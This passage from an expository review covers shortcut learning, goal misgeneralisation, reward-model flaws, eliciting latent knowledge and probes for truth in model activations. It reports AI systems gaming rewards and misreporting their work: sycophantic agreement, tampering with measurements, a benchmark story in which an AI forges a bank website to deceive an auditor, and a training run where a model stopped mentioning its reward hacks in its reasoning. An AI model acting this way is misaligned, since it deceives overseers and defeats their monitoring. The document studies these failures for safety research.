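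A simpler method, sampling training examples equally often from each group, reached 88.0 per cent worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds, so balancing the groups accounts for most of the gain there. It did not help on the contradiction task, where its worst-group accuracy was 64.8 per cent, compared with 66.4 for ordinary training and 77.7 for group DRO.

The choice of pictures within each group can matter as much as the balance between groups. *Mind the Tail* (2026) trained classifiers on selected parts of Waterbirds. Random selection gave a worst-group accuracy of 52.3 per cent, and a selection with a better mix of groups gave 63.7 per cent. With that better mix, choosing difficult pictures lowered the accuracy to 52.2 per cent, while choosing easy ones gave 64.0 per cent. A few clear pictures of water birds on land may therefore help more than the same number of confusing ones.

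### Looking for a relation that holds everywhere

Group DRO requires a background label for every training picture, so the developer must already have identified the shortcut. *Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019) proposes a method that requires only a record of which environment each example came from, such as a region or a hospital. Developers often have this information at first, but usually lose it by shuffling their data.

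The method, known as IRM, splits the network into a part Φ that computes features and a classifier w that turns them into an answer. With R^e as the average loss in environment e, it looks for

min over Φ and w of Σ R^e(w ∘ Φ), where w is the best classifier on Φ in every environment

The background is right 95 per cent of the time in the first region and 70 per cent in the second, so no single level of confidence in it is best in both. The animal reading is right 90 per cent of the time in each. Using both cues also fails the condition, because when they conflict, the animal reading is right 32 per cent of the time in the first region and 79 per cent in the second. Only features that leave out the background allow the same useful classifier to be best in both regions. This remains true if nine-tenths of the photographs come from the first region, a mix for which ordinary training would favour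 the background.

Checking the condition exactly would mean solving a separate training problem for every environment at every step. Arjovsky and colleagues replace it with a penalty:

Σ [R^e(Φ) + λ × (slope of R^e(w × Φ) at w = 1)²]

Here Φ gives the network's score directly, and w is a single number that multiplies it. The slope is zero if making all the scores slightly larger or smaller would not reduce the loss in that environment. A classifier that had 82.5 per cent confidence in the background everywhere would incur a penalty in both regions, because its confidence would be too low in the first and too high in the second. The constant λ sets the weight of the penalty.

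The main test of IRM used coloured digits like those in the work on gradient starvation. Colour matched the label 80 per cent of the time in one training environment and 90 per cent in the other. Pooling the two environments doesn't stop a classifier from relying on colour, because colour matches the label 85 per cent of the time in the combined set and the digit's shape only 75 per cent. In the test environment, colour matched the label only 10 per cent of the time. Ordinary training scored 17.1 per cent there, and IRM scored 66.9 per cent. A network given the digits in grey scored 73.0 per cent, so IRM had removed most but not all of the dependence on colour.

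Two environments were enough for one misleading cue, but real images contain many. Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020), in *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*, analyse data made from stable features, whose relation to the label never changes, and environmental features, whose relation to the label differs between environments. If the features combine linearly, IRM finds the stable ones when

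E > d

where E is the number of environments and d the number of dimensions in the environmental features. With fewer environments, the solution relies on environmental features. Suppose grass is a better cue in the first region and bright light is a better cue in the second. Some combination of the two can then have the same relation to the label in both regions, although neither does alone. Rosenfeld and colleagues prove that a classifier using only such features can even have a lower training loss than the one the method is meant to find.

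Their result for nonlinear data is worse for IRM. A classifier can come very close to satisfying IRM's penalised objective and nearly match the intended classifier on the training data. In a sufficiently different environment, it can still behave like an ordinary classifier, and its accuracy is almost zero if the misleading relations are reversed there. The proof shows that such a classifier exists but doesn't show that training will find it. *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (2021) adds that the practical version of IRM can miss the intended relation even in simple problems like those that motivated it.

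### Retraining only the last layer

All these methods change how the whole network learns. Kirichenko and colleagues instead start from their finding that a network trained in the ordinary way on Waterbirds already recognises the birds well when the background is plain grey. If the features are there, the fault lies in how the last layer weighs them. Their method has three steps:

1. Train a network on all the data in the ordinary way.
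2. Collect a small set with equal numbers from every group, by keeping all the examples from the smallest group and a random selection of the same size from each of the others.
3. Discard the last layer and fit a new one to this set, leaving the rest of the network unchanged.

They repeated the last two steps with ten random selections and averaged the results. Worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds rose from 74.9 to 92.9 per cent, slightly above group DRO's 91.4. On the celebrity photographs it rose from 46.9 to 88.3 per cent, close to group DRO's 88.9. On the contradiction task it reached only 74.7 per cent, below group DRO's 77.7. The developer has to label the backgrounds in a small set of pictures rather than the whole training set.

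Retraining only the last layer can reweigh the features a network has already learned, but it can't add new ones. When Kirichenko and colleagues retrained the last layer of an ImageNet network on restyled images, its shape bias rose only from 21.4 to 34.0 per cent, whereas training the whole network on those images produced a shape bias of 81 per cent. Le and colleagues also found that a retrained classifier can remain susceptible to misleading cues.

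### What happens without exceptions

The Waterbirds training set normally includes 240 pictures in which the bird and background don't match. Roder and Schweighofer trained networks with and without these pictures. Comparing the results shows which methods depend on the mismatched pictures.

| Method | What the developer supplies about the shortcut | Worst group, with exceptions | Worst group, without |
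|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | Nothing | 74.9% | 33.4% |
| Group DRO | The background of every picture | 82.2% | 27.6% |
| Last-layer retraining | Backgrounds for a small balanced set | 90.7% | 15.1% |
| Background swapping | The object's position in 287 pictures | Above 92% | 92.2% |

When the training data contained no birds on mismatched backgrounds, group DRO and last-layer retraining did worse than ordinary training. They can change the balance between water birds on water and land birds on land, but the background still predicts the label perfectly in both groups. Background swapping works because the developer adds information that the labels lack, namely that everything outside the bird is irrelevant. It would not help with a shortcut inside the object, such as the pattern of a coat.

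Group DRO's 82.2 per cent is well below the 91.4 per cent that Sagawa and colleagues reported. A likely reason is that Roder and Schweighofer used ordinary accuracy to decide when to stop training, whereas Sagawa and colleagues used worst-group accuracy, which again requires knowing the backgrounds. Other methods have the same requirement. *Spurious Correlation-Aware Embedding Regularization for Worst-Group Robustness* (2025) notes that even the methods in its comparison that train without group labels use them to choose the final model.

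*Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) argues that such tests overestimate how well the methods would work in practice. Its own tests use little data and keep the misleading relation strong in the tuning examples, so the rare groups are almost missing there too. It also runs each method again with group labels inferred by a program, because developers rarely have accurate ones.

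Knowledge from earlier training can replace exceptions. *Birds of a Feather Flock Together* (2026) reports worst-group accuracy above 90 per cent on Waterbirds for models first trained on pictures and text, then trained on bird pictures that included no exceptions. The models had probably seen birds in many settings before. Telling such a model to ignore the background is less effective. When Roder and Schweighofer did this with Qwen3-VL, without training it on the birds, its worst-group accuracy was 70.6 per cent.

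### How often ordinary training does as well

Waterbirds has a single, known shortcut. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) reports a broader test, which compared nine training methods on seven collections of images. Each collection had several sources, such as photographs, cartoons, sketches and art in one of them. The researchers trained networks on all but one source and tested them on the remaining one, using the same network design and the same effort in choosing settings for every method. The comparison required training 45,900 networks.

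Ordinary training averaged 67.0 per cent accuracy, compared with 66.0 for IRM and 65.5 for group DRO with sources as the groups. The best method, CORAL, which makes the features from different sources have similar statistics, averaged 67.2. No method beat ordinary training by more than one point on average, however the settings were chosen. Ordinary training also outperformed the published results of specialised methods, probably because those studies had used smaller networks and less varied training pictures.

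Six of this benchmark's seven collections don't test shortcuts directly, because their sources differ in how the images look but probably not in how an image relates to its label. A classifier trained on photographs may fail on sketches because it has never seen one, even if it hasn't followed a misleading cue. IRM should have an advantage on the seventh collection, the coloured digits. When Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz chose the settings using data from the training sources, IRM scored 51.8 per cent and ordinary training scored 52.0. When they used data from the test source, IRM scored 70.2 and ordinary training scored 58.5. IRM could find a better rule, but data from the training sources didn't indicate which settings would produce it.

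Later results are similar. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) reports average scores across five collections of 63.3 per cent for ordinary training, 61.6 for IRM, 60.9 for group DRO and 64.6 for CORAL. *Domain Generalization Under Posterior Drift* (2025) cites the same pattern on WILDS, a benchmark of shifts that occur in practice. It also cites theoretical work showing that, under common assumptions, no method can fundamentally improve on ordinary training's worst case. In October 2026, *A Controlled Evaluation of Curvature Inspired Scalar Feature Scaling for Domain Generalization* reported 384 runs of a newer method. The method had no advantage over ordinary training, and its estimated accuracy was lower on all four datasets.

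*Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* objects that averages can hide real gains, since a method could do much better in the few most difficult environments and slightly worse in the others without changing its average. The thesis recommends testing in many environments and reporting how a method does in the bad ones. This is a fair criticism of the benchmark, because a hospital needs a method that works for its own patients, not just on average across hospitals. But the developer still has to choose a method before seeing those environments, and Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz point out that each method makes an assumption about them that can't be tested with the training data.

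The information given to a method may matter more than its formula, which would explain both sets of results. Group DRO improved worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds by 28 points when it was given the groups that defined the shortcut, but it produced no average gain when the groups were just different sources of pictures.

### Learning several rules and asking which is meant

Sometimes the developer doesn't know which cue is the shortcut, and the labelled data contain no examples where the shortcut and the hidden property disagree. *Diversify and Disambiguate* (Lee, Yao and Finn, 2022) addresses this case by training a network to learn more than one rule. The network computes one set of features and has two or more final parts, called heads, each of which makes its own prediction. The method trains every head to fit the labelled pictures, and trains the heads to predict independently of one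 another on unlabelled pictures from the place where the classifier will be used.

The training loss is

Σ L(head i) + λ₁ × Σ I(head i; head j) + λ₂ × Σ D(head i)

L is the usual loss on the labelled pictures. I is the mutual information between two heads' answers on the unlabelled ones, a measure of how much one answer reveals about the other. D penalises a head that gives nearly all the unlabelled pictures the same answer.

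Suppose the unlabelled pictures contain equal numbers of cows on grass, cows on sand, camels on grass and camels on sand. A head that classifies by animal and a head that classifies by background agree on half of them. Knowing one head's answer doesn't help predict the other's, so their mutual information is zero. Two identical heads would have one bit of mutual information, and so would two heads that always gave opposite answers, because they would also depend on the same cue. This is why Lee and colleagues reward independence rather than just disagreement.

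A person can choose between the heads by labeling the pictures on which the heads disagree most. A single labeled picture, such as one of a cow on sand, can be enough. If no label is available, a heat map of the regions each head uses may show how the heads differ. On images that paired a digit with a vehicle, one head used the digit and the other used the vehicle, so a person who knew the task could pick the right head.

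When every labelled Waterbirds image showed the bird on its usual background, the head chosen with 16 extra labels had a worst-group accuracy of 82.4 per cent. Two separately trained networks reached only 34.8 per cent because both learned the background. With 4 extra labels, the method outperformed two others that used 128 extra labels for further training. It was also 90.4 per cent accurate at detecting tumours in tissue images from a hospital that had supplied no labelled training images, compared with 86.7 per cent for the best other method.

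The method did less well on the celebrity photographs, where its worst-group accuracy was 55.0 per cent. A rival method reached 81.1 per cent when tuned with group labels and 40.6 per cent when tuned without them. The approach also needs unlabelled pictures in which the cues disagree, and one of its heads must learn the intended rule. If one head followed the background and the other followed the lighting, a label for a cow on sand would only select the better of two shortcuts.

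### The agent that went right

The same ambiguity arises when a system learns from rewards instead of labels. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained an agent, a network that chooses actions, to play the video game CoinRun. The agent starts at the left of a level and must get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin, which gives a reward of 10, the only reward in the game. During training the coin was always at the right-hand end, so going right earned the same reward as going for the coin on every level.

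The researchers then put the coin in random places. The agent still avoided the obstacles skilfully, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. They call this goal misgeneralisation, because the agent kept its skills while pursuing something other than what the reward was for. Varying the layout and difficulty of the training levels did not prevent this, because the coin was always at the end.

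An agent that runs right will often touch a coin that lies in its path. *CoinRun* (2023) reports that a standard agent got the moved coin in 59.13 per cent of levels, and discusses whether it was aiming for the coin or only picking it up in passing. To address this, Langosco and colleagues calculated how often an agent that could not see the coin would hit it. Their agent missed the coin somewhat less often than such an agent would, so the coin had some influence on its behaviour.

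Placing the coin at random in just 2 per cent of training levels made the agent much less likely to run past it, and randomising more levels helped further. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) repeated the experiment with coins spread over only the rightmost 20 per cent of each training level, and the agent then sought coins anywhere in the level. These small changes work because an agent that runs past the coin loses the reward, and the coin is easy to see. Both of the cues the agent could follow were visible, so the experiment does not show that 2 per cent would be enough for a property that is hard to detect.

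Another experiment by Langosco and colleagues needed much more variation in training. A mouse trained to find cheese in the upper right corner of a maze went to that corner even when the cheese was elsewhere. As the area where the cheese could appear during training grew, the mouse did better in mazes with the cheese anywhere, but the mouse still relied on location until the area was quite large.

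If informative levels are rare, training can repeat them more often. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) selects levels by regret, the difference between the best possible reward and the reward the agent gets. If a mouse heads for the corner, regret is zero when the cheese is there and high when it is elsewhere, so training repeats the rare levels with cheese elsewhere. Group DRO similarly gives more weight to groups with high loss. Selecting levels by regret led the mouse to seek the cheese in some cases, while drawing levels at random gave low rewards in all of them.

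The method also requires the reward to be correct on those rare levels. A game's code always tracks where the cheese is, but if a person awarded the points and mistook an empty corner for success, repeating the level would strengthen the wrong goal.

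## Training signals for safety properties that people cannot directly check

Programs do not record many of the properties that matter in AI safety, such as whether an answer is true or an action is harmless, so developers ask people to judge them. The label then describes how the answer or action looked to a person. That judgement is often right, but it is only another cue to the hidden property, and training will not correct a model that predicts the judgements perfectly, even where they are wrong.

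### Ratings with a shared fault

Companies often use reward models to train chatbots. In a common design, raters pick the better of two answers, A and B, and the reward model gives each answer a score r such that

P(rater prefers A) = 1/(1 + e^(−(r_A − r_B)))

Suppose raters choose the longer of two equally good answers 60 per cent of the time. The reward model fits their choices best when it scores the longer answer higher by log(0.6/0.4) ≈ 0.41. Collecting more comparisons makes the estimate of this difference more precise but doesn't remove it, because more data averages out only the raters' random errors, not the errors they share. A chatbot trained to maximise the score will tend to pad its answers.

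Ratings can also favour agreement with the user, which teaches a model sycophancy, the habit of agreeing regardless of the facts. Harris, Corra and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation-Conditioned Training*, describe this as a typical systematic error, in which a simple but unwanted rule explains so much of the feedback that the model learns it. They built a small example with the language model Qwen2.5-7B. The model saw a one-digit addition and a user's answer, and had to decide whether the answer was correct. It received these rewards:

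| User's answer | Model agrees | Model disagrees |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 1 or s, whichever is larger | 0 |
| Wrong | s | 1 |

Here s is the evaluator's suggestibility, which varied between 0.5 and 1.5 during training. If s averages 1, agreeing with a wrong sum gets the same average reward as disagreeing. A model without access to s can therefore get as much reward on average by always agreeing as by doing the arithmetic.

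Ordinary training on this reward left the rate of false agreement at 47.9 per cent, about where it had started. Harris and colleagues then added a label to each prompt that described how suggestible the evaluator was. After training, they gave the model a label it had never seen, describing an evaluator who could not be swayed. False agreement fell to 21.6 per cent on average, and accuracy was 73.8 per cent, compared with 51.5 per cent after ordinary training. Randomly assigned labels did not help. The model learned to use the label in only six of the nine training runs and stayed sycophantic in the other three.

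They also trained a model on political articles with a known slant. Before this training, 82.0 per cent of the model's answers were even-handed. Afterwards, the figure was 64.8 per cent with correct labels and 49.8 per cent without labels, so the labels prevented a little under half of the drop. An AI model closely related to the one that wrote the articles graded the answers, which may have affected the scores.

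In both experiments, the researchers knew exactly how faulty each piece of feedback was. A company seldom knows which of its raters' judgements are wrong, but it might have less exact information, such as how long a rater spent on an answer or whether the rater ran the code, and it could put that in the label instead.

Paired answers, such as those in *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics*, can also correct a reward model. People can reformat an answer and label the two versions a tie without knowing whether the answer is true, but to label a pair that differs in quality, they have to know which answer is better.

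A developer can sometimes put a bug into working code, so that the label is correct even if no rater would have noticed the bug. But the reward model is trained only on the kinds of bug the developer thought of, and it may still give high scores to code with a fault that nobody anticipated.

### The diamond and the camera

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), examines this problem using an imaginary vault where an AI system operates machinery to protect a diamond. The owner can watch the room through a camera but does not understand most of what the machinery does.

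The system works in three steps:

1. A network called the predictor receives the camera's footage and a possible sequence of actions, and predicts what the camera will show next.
2. A second model, trained on human judgements, rates the predicted footage.
3. The system carries out the actions whose predicted footage has the best rating.

Some sequences of actions would block the camera with a screen that shows the diamond safely in place. The footage looks perfect, so these actions get a high rating even if a thief has taken the diamond. Yet the predictor can only forecast this footage correctly if its network encodes the fact that the screen will go up. The difficulty is getting the network to output that fact.

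An obvious approach is to add a second output, the reporter, which reads the predictor's internal activations and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still in the room?" Developers would train it on scenes simple enough for people to be sure of the answer. Christiano and colleagues describe two rules that the reporter could learn. A direct translator reports what the predictor has inferred about the diamond. A human simulator predicts what a person would believe after seeing the footage and the actions, and gives that as its answer.

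| Scene | Person's label | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| The diamond is safe | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A thief takes it in full view | No | No | No |
| A thief takes it behind a perfect screen | Yes | No | Yes |

Suppose the training set has 1,000 scenes and people label all of them correctly. The direct translator and the human simulator both match every label, so they have the same loss. If 20 of the scenes instead contain a perfect screen that fools the labellers, the human simulator still matches all 1,000 labels, but the direct translator matches only 980. In a set of a million scenes with the same share of mistakes, the direct translator would disagree with 20,000 labels. Careful labelling can therefore remove the direct translator's disadvantage, but it can't give it a lower loss than the human simulator.

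The second test of tracking applies here. The diamond disappears while the footage stays the same, but the sequence of actions in the input still contains evidence of the theft, so a reporter that tracks the diamond should change its answer.

### Remedies and counterexamples

Christiano and colleagues looked for a training method that would work regardless of how the predictor worked internally. They rejected a proposal if they could describe one plausible situation in which training would still produce a human simulator. Their counterexamples therefore show that a method could fail, but not how often it would.

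One proposal is to have the person who plans the tampering write the label. Suppose people could think of a hundred flaws in the camera's software. An operator finds three of them and exploits one. An observer who happens to check three others sees nothing wrong and would give the wrong label, but the operator knows the right one. A reporter that copies the observer therefore makes errors in training. But a reporter that simulates a person who checks all hundred flaws gets every label right, even though it would miss an attack based on physics that no person understands.

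AI assistants could teach people more physics before they label the scenes. Christiano and colleagues object that training a network may be a more efficient way to discover such facts than any process that explains them to people, so the predictor could still rely on facts that even the best-informed person has not learned. People might instead adopt whatever model of the world makes the best predictions, but that model might contain nothing recognisable as a diamond, and they could not then use it to label the scenes.

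Other proposals leave the labels alone and penalise features that a human simulator is likely to have.

| What training penalises | Why this might favour the translator | How a simulator could still win |
|---|---|---|
| Complexity | Simulating a person requires a model of everything the person believes | If the predictor thinks in atoms, even "diamond" may be complicated to translate |
| Computation time | The predictor has already done the reasoning, so the translator can look up the result | People's reasoning about the training scenes may be quick to copy |
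| Use of the predictor's last steps | The translator needs the diamond's fate, while the simulator needs the finished footage | After a thief hacks the camera, what people will believe may be settled before the theft is |
| Inconsistent answers across scenes | True answers fit together | The reporter could learn to invent answers that fit together |

Christiano and colleagues thought penalizing computation time was more promising than penalizing complexity, because a cleverly chosen set of training scenes might make simulating human reasoning take enough computation for the penalty to discourage it. They also thought some consistency check might work.

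The Alignment Research Center (ARC) then invited the public to propose better methods. *ELK prize results* reports that ARC received 197 proposals and awarded $274,000 across 32 prizes and 24 honourable mentions. Several people suggested rewarding a reporter whose answers differ between scenes with identical footage, since a human simulator would give the same answers for all of them. A dishonest reporter could earn this reward by choosing its answers at random from those that fit the footage.

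A more inventive proposal is to penalise a reporter during training if its answers jump when the predictor's activations have barely changed. For example, in a series of thefts, the screen might go up in one second, then half a second, then a quarter, until on the tenth attempt it goes up between two frames of the video, where nobody can see it. The human simulator would report the first nine thefts but say the diamond is safe in the tenth, although the tenth theft is almost the same as the ninth. However, a predictor might represent the world in something like sentences. Adding the word "not" would then change the activations only slightly while greatly changing the facts they describe, so an honest reporter's answers would jump too.

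Every remedy fails on at least one counterexample, though several now fail only under quite special assumptions. Christiano put the chance that a solution exists for the worst case at perhaps 50 per cent. A developer could also succeed without such a solution, since ordinary training may happen to find the direct translator. The experiments on simplicity bias suggest that this depends on which rule is easier for the network to learn, and nobody has a general way to predict that.

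### Honest answers and approved answers

Later work has made the problem more precise. Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, distinguish truthful answers, which match the facts, from honest ones, which report what the model itself thinks most likely. If the model observes x and someone asks about a variable Y, the answer y is honest when

P(Y = y | x) ≥ P(Y = y′ | x) for every other answer y′

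where P is the probability according to the model's own beliefs. Friedl and colleagues prove that, in suitable conditions, a capable enough model with enough information is honest exactly when it is truthful. Rewarding true answers therefore looks like a good way to train honesty. However, an evaluator can only reward the answers that the evaluator believes to be true.

They prove two results about such evaluators. If an evaluator makes mistakes during training that follow a learnable pattern, every model that earns the highest possible reward under all conditions will give the evaluator's answer, even when the model believes something else. If the evaluator makes no mistakes during training but would make some elsewhere, training may produce either a model that gives the evaluator's answer or an honest one. The second result assumes that the training method does not favor one model over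 another when both perform equally well.

Their example is a model that learns to judge whether code is correct. A human engineer labels the training code without error. The model could learn to predict whether the code works or whether the engineer would approve it, and both rules fit the training labels perfectly. The rules give different answers on code with a bug too subtle for the engineer to find, which is where the developer most needs the model's help.

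The first result concerns models that have learned the evaluator's mistakes perfectly, but real training often stops short of that. Harris and colleagues cite 2023 experiments by Burns and colleagues in which a strong language model learned from a weaker model's labels. The strong model corrected some of the weaker model's errors without seeing the right answers. It did better when it was first trained on unlabeled material related to the task, perhaps because this made the true distinction easier to learn than the weaker model's mistakes.

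The second result rules out a guarantee of honesty but does not show how likely honesty is. It also does not rule out methods that favour one model over another based on the models' internal workings. For example, a developer could use probes to check whether a model's answers match its internal activations.

### Three good readings and no diamond

*Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues, 2023) adapts the vault scenario into a test for language models. It defines measurement tampering as altering several measurements so that a good outcome appears to have happened when it has not. A coding model would do this if it forced a program's tests to pass without fixing the program.

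One of their four datasets consists of short Python programs, each of which creates a vault containing a diamond. A "protector" takes between one and four actions, and a "robber" takes between three and five. The program then prints three measurements: the greatest shine of any object in the vault, the greatest hardness, and the vault's description of its contents. In one program, the robber removes the diamond but all three measurements still look right, because a rock as hard as a diamond remains in the vault and the protector has overwritten the code that reports the shine and the description.

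The model has to decide whether the diamond is really there, but its training data include only the programs and the measurements. In 5,000 trusted examples, the programs use 29 simple kinds of action that never produce good measurements without a diamond, so the measurements can serve as correct labels. Another 20,000 examples, which are untrusted, also include 76 more complicated kinds of action.

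| Untrusted examples | Share |
|---|---|
| Diamond present, all three measurements good | 40% |
| Diamond gone, all three measurements good | 10% |
| All three measurements bad | 35% |
| Measurements disagree | 15% |

A model that answers "diamond" whenever all three measurements are good is right on every trusted example, just as the human simulator is right on every easy scene. On untrusted examples with three good measurements, it is right 40/50 = 80 per cent of the time, but wrong whenever someone has tampered. Roger and colleagues therefore score a method by the probability that it ranks a random example with a real diamond above a random example of successful tampering. A method that only predicts the measurements has no basis for ranking one above the other, so it should score about 0.5.

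When the researchers trained a model on the true labels, it learned the task easily. The programs therefore contain enough evidence and the model can use it, but ordinary training lacks a signal that rewards using it. The methods they tried without true labels beat simple baselines on most of the four datasets but did not reach the best possible performance.

A second dataset has 3,825 training stories about an AI system that must earn a certain profit. An auditor checks the bank's website, calls the bank and analyses the transactions. In one story the AI plans to forge the website and send the auditor a deceptive email. All three checks pass and the profit is real in 16 per cent of the stories, while all three pass and the profit is not real in 13 per cent. When all three checks pass, then, the profit is real only 55 per cent of the time. GPT-4 wrote the stories, and the labels for what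 the auditor would find and whether the money was really there are also GPT-4's judgments.

These datasets make tampering easier to study than it would be in practice. The researchers wrote the tampering into the examples, whereas a model trained to get good readings might discover methods nobody had thought of. The diamond test also leaves out programs in which the diamond is safe but a measurement would have looked good even if the diamond were gone. A method could therefore score well by detecting signs of tampering, without tracking whether the diamond is safe. Roger and colleagues accept this because detecting tampering would remove the incentive to tamper, as would tracking the diamond.

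### A penalty on written reasoning

Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers can read it for signs of reward hacking, which means getting a high score without doing the task as intended. These signs are useful only as long as they keep appearing when a model hacks. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a Google training run in which a penalty for reward hacking accidentally applied to the reasoning as well.

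Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes a small training run that was not part of any production model. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the main passage. During training, words associated with hacking became 61 per cent less frequent in the model's reasoning, while signs of hacking in its solutions became 26 per cent more frequent. The share of hacks that the model did not mention rose from 11.2 to 36.4 per cent.

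Suppose the model hacked 100 tasks at the start and mentioned 89 of these hacks. If the number of hacks grew by 26 per cent, as the signs of hacking did, there were 126 at the end. The model would have mentioned 80 of them and not mentioned 46, up from 11. On these rough figures, unmentioned hacks quadrupled while mentioned ones fell by only a tenth. Suspicious words fell much more, by 61 per cent, perhaps because the model also used fewer or different words for the hacks it still mentioned. Anyone who judged the run by those words would have thought that hacking had become much rarer.

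Google also examined a comparable run in which the training signal did not depend on the model's reasoning. In that run, the model mentioned hacking about as often at the end as at the beginning. This is good evidence that penalising the reasoning caused the model to stop mentioning hacking in the other run, though one small run can't show how large the effect would be in another model. Google considers this a reason not to penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

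The episode resembles the vault example, where choosing actions by how their footage looks makes the footage a less reliable sign of whether the diamond is still there. If developers want to use a model's reasoning to find out what the model is doing, they have to keep that reasoning out of the reward. Otherwise, the model can score better by changing its reasoning without changing its behavior.

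### What different signals observe

When developers can't trust people's first impressions as labels, the most direct alternative is to wait for the outcome. Friedl and colleagues give the example of Neptune, whose position astronomers had inferred from irregularities in the orbit of Uranus. In September 1846 Johann Galle observed the planet through a telescope and corrected the predicted position by one degree. Similarly, a biopsy can settle what a scan showed. These labels come from the outcome itself, so a model that only predicts what people believed beforehand gets some of them wrong.

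Waiting for outcomes before labeling is slow, and some outcomes never become visible. In one version of the vault story, the thief's screen later rips and the owner discovers the theft. If a more careful thief leaves no trace, the owner will label the scene "safe" no matter how long they wait. Delayed labels also arrive too late to prevent the harm they record, which is a serious limitation if a single failure would be catastrophic.

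Developers can find out sooner by having experts audit a random sample, spending hours on cases that ordinary raters judge in minutes. If the experts find no falsehoods in 300 random answers, the true rate of falsehoods is probably below 1 per cent, because a rate of 1 per cent would produce such a sample only about 5 per cent of the time. This estimate applies to the population the sample came from and may not hold after further training, since the model may learn to give new false answers that look good.

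A few correct labels can also change what a model learns, as they did for the bird classifiers and the CoinRun agent. But people can check for a bird or a coin much more easily than for a falsehood.

Rare audits also need large penalties if they are to discourage hacking. Suppose a hack earns 1 point when nobody audits it and loses P points when someone does, while an honest failure earns nothing. If auditors check a share q of cases and always detect hacks, hacking pays on average unless

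P > (1 − q)/q

If auditors check 1 per cent of cases, the penalty has to exceed 99 points. Auditors also don't always detect hacks. The forged bank website in the profit stories would deceive an auditor who relied on it, just as it would a casual visitor.

Using several measurements helps if they fail for different reasons. If three sensors each give a false good reading 10 per cent of the time, independently of one another, all three will be wrong together only 0.1 per cent of the time. That figure no longer applies if a system searches for actions that make all three look good, because their errors are then no longer independent. Christiano and colleagues think installing many sensors is sensible, but they consider it dangerous to rely on adding ever more of them to protect the diamond from the owner's own AI system.

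A developer can get more from an extra sensor by using its readings to label the training data and withholding them from the model. A reporter that simulates a person watching the ordinary camera will then be wrong whenever the extra sensor shows something the camera missed. The direct translator does better because it uses everything the predictor has inferred. But a more elaborate simulator could predict the hidden sensor's reading and report what a person would conclude from both the camera and the sensor. It would be wrong only when tampering made the extra sensor's readings misleading too, and the labels would also be wrong in those cases.

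If no available check can settle the hard cases, the developer has to train on easy ones and hope that the model learns the intended rule. Results from Burns and colleagues show that this can partly work, as do the six runs in which Harris and colleagues' model responded correctly to a stricter evaluator than any in its training.

Faults can also carry over from easy cases to hard ones. In *supervised finetuning on low harm reward hacking generalises*, researchers trained a model to hack tasks where hacking caused only minor harm. On tasks where hacking caused serious harm, its success rate at hacking then rose from 28 to 78 per cent. The tasks were artificial and similar in structure, which probably helped the habit spread. A developer who relies on easy cases therefore needs some hard cases with verified answers, kept out of training, to test which rule the model has learned.

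## Detecting truth and deception from a model's internal activations

A developer who cannot check a model's answer directly can look for evidence inside the model. In the vault example, the predictor had to encode the theft to forecast the faked footage, although nothing in the footage showed it. A language model's activations may likewise contain evidence of the truth that its output lacks. *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (Burns, Ye et al., 2022) argues that ordinary training can lead a model to represent whether a statement is true, because this is useful for many tasks. The same training can make the output false, for example when a model that imitates human writing repeats common misconceptions.

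### Building a linear probe

The simplest tool for finding such evidence is a linear probe. Building one takes five steps:

1. The researcher collects texts and labels each one, for example as true or false.
2. The researcher runs each text through the model and records the activations at one layer, often at the last token (a word or piece of a word).
3. A fitting procedure finds the weights that best predict the labels from the activations. The model itself does not change.
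4. The researcher chooses a score above which the probe raises an alarm, usually by trying it on ordinary conversations.
5. The researcher tests the probe on texts of a different kind from those in step 1.

The probe computes

p(x) = σ(w · φ(x) + b), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z))

Here φ(x) is the list of activations for text x, w is a list of weights of the same length, and b is a constant. The product w · φ(x) is the sum of the activations, each multiplied by its weight, and σ turns the total into a probability. Suppose there are only two activations, with weights 2 and −1, and b is 0. A text with activations 1.5 and 0.5 gets a total of 2.5 and a probability of 0.92. A text with activations 0.2 and 1.4 gets a total of −1 and a probability of 0.27.

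Probes are usually fitted with logistic regression, which minimises the same log-loss that trains many image classifiers. Tillman and Mossing (2025), in *Investigating task-specific prompts and sparse autoencoders for activation monitoring*, treat such a probe as the baseline for monitoring a model's activations. A simpler method sets w to the average activations for the true texts minus the average for the false ones.

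A probe is a trained classifier, so it can learn shortcuts. For example, if all the false statements in the training set are about chemistry, the probe could learn to detect the topic instead of falsehood. Only the last step would reveal this.

### Finding truth without labels

Labels are hardest to get where a developer most needs a probe, on questions that people cannot answer. Burns and colleagues therefore designed a method that needs none, contrast-consistent search (CCS). It turns each question into two statements, such as "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No". One of them must be true and the other false. Call them x⁺ and x⁻. CCS looks for a probe that minimises the average over all questions of

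[p(x⁺) − (1 − p(x⁻))]² + min{p(x⁺), p(x⁻)}²

The first term penalises a probe whose two probabilities don't add up to 1. A probe could avoid that penalty by assigning 0.5 to every statement, so the second term penalises a lack of confidence. Probabilities of 0.9 and 0.2 give a loss of 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05, while 0.5 and 0.5 give 0.25. Before fitting the probe, the researchers subtract the average activations of all the "Yes" statements from each "Yes" statement's activations, and do the same for the "No" statements, so that the probe doesn't just detect the last word.

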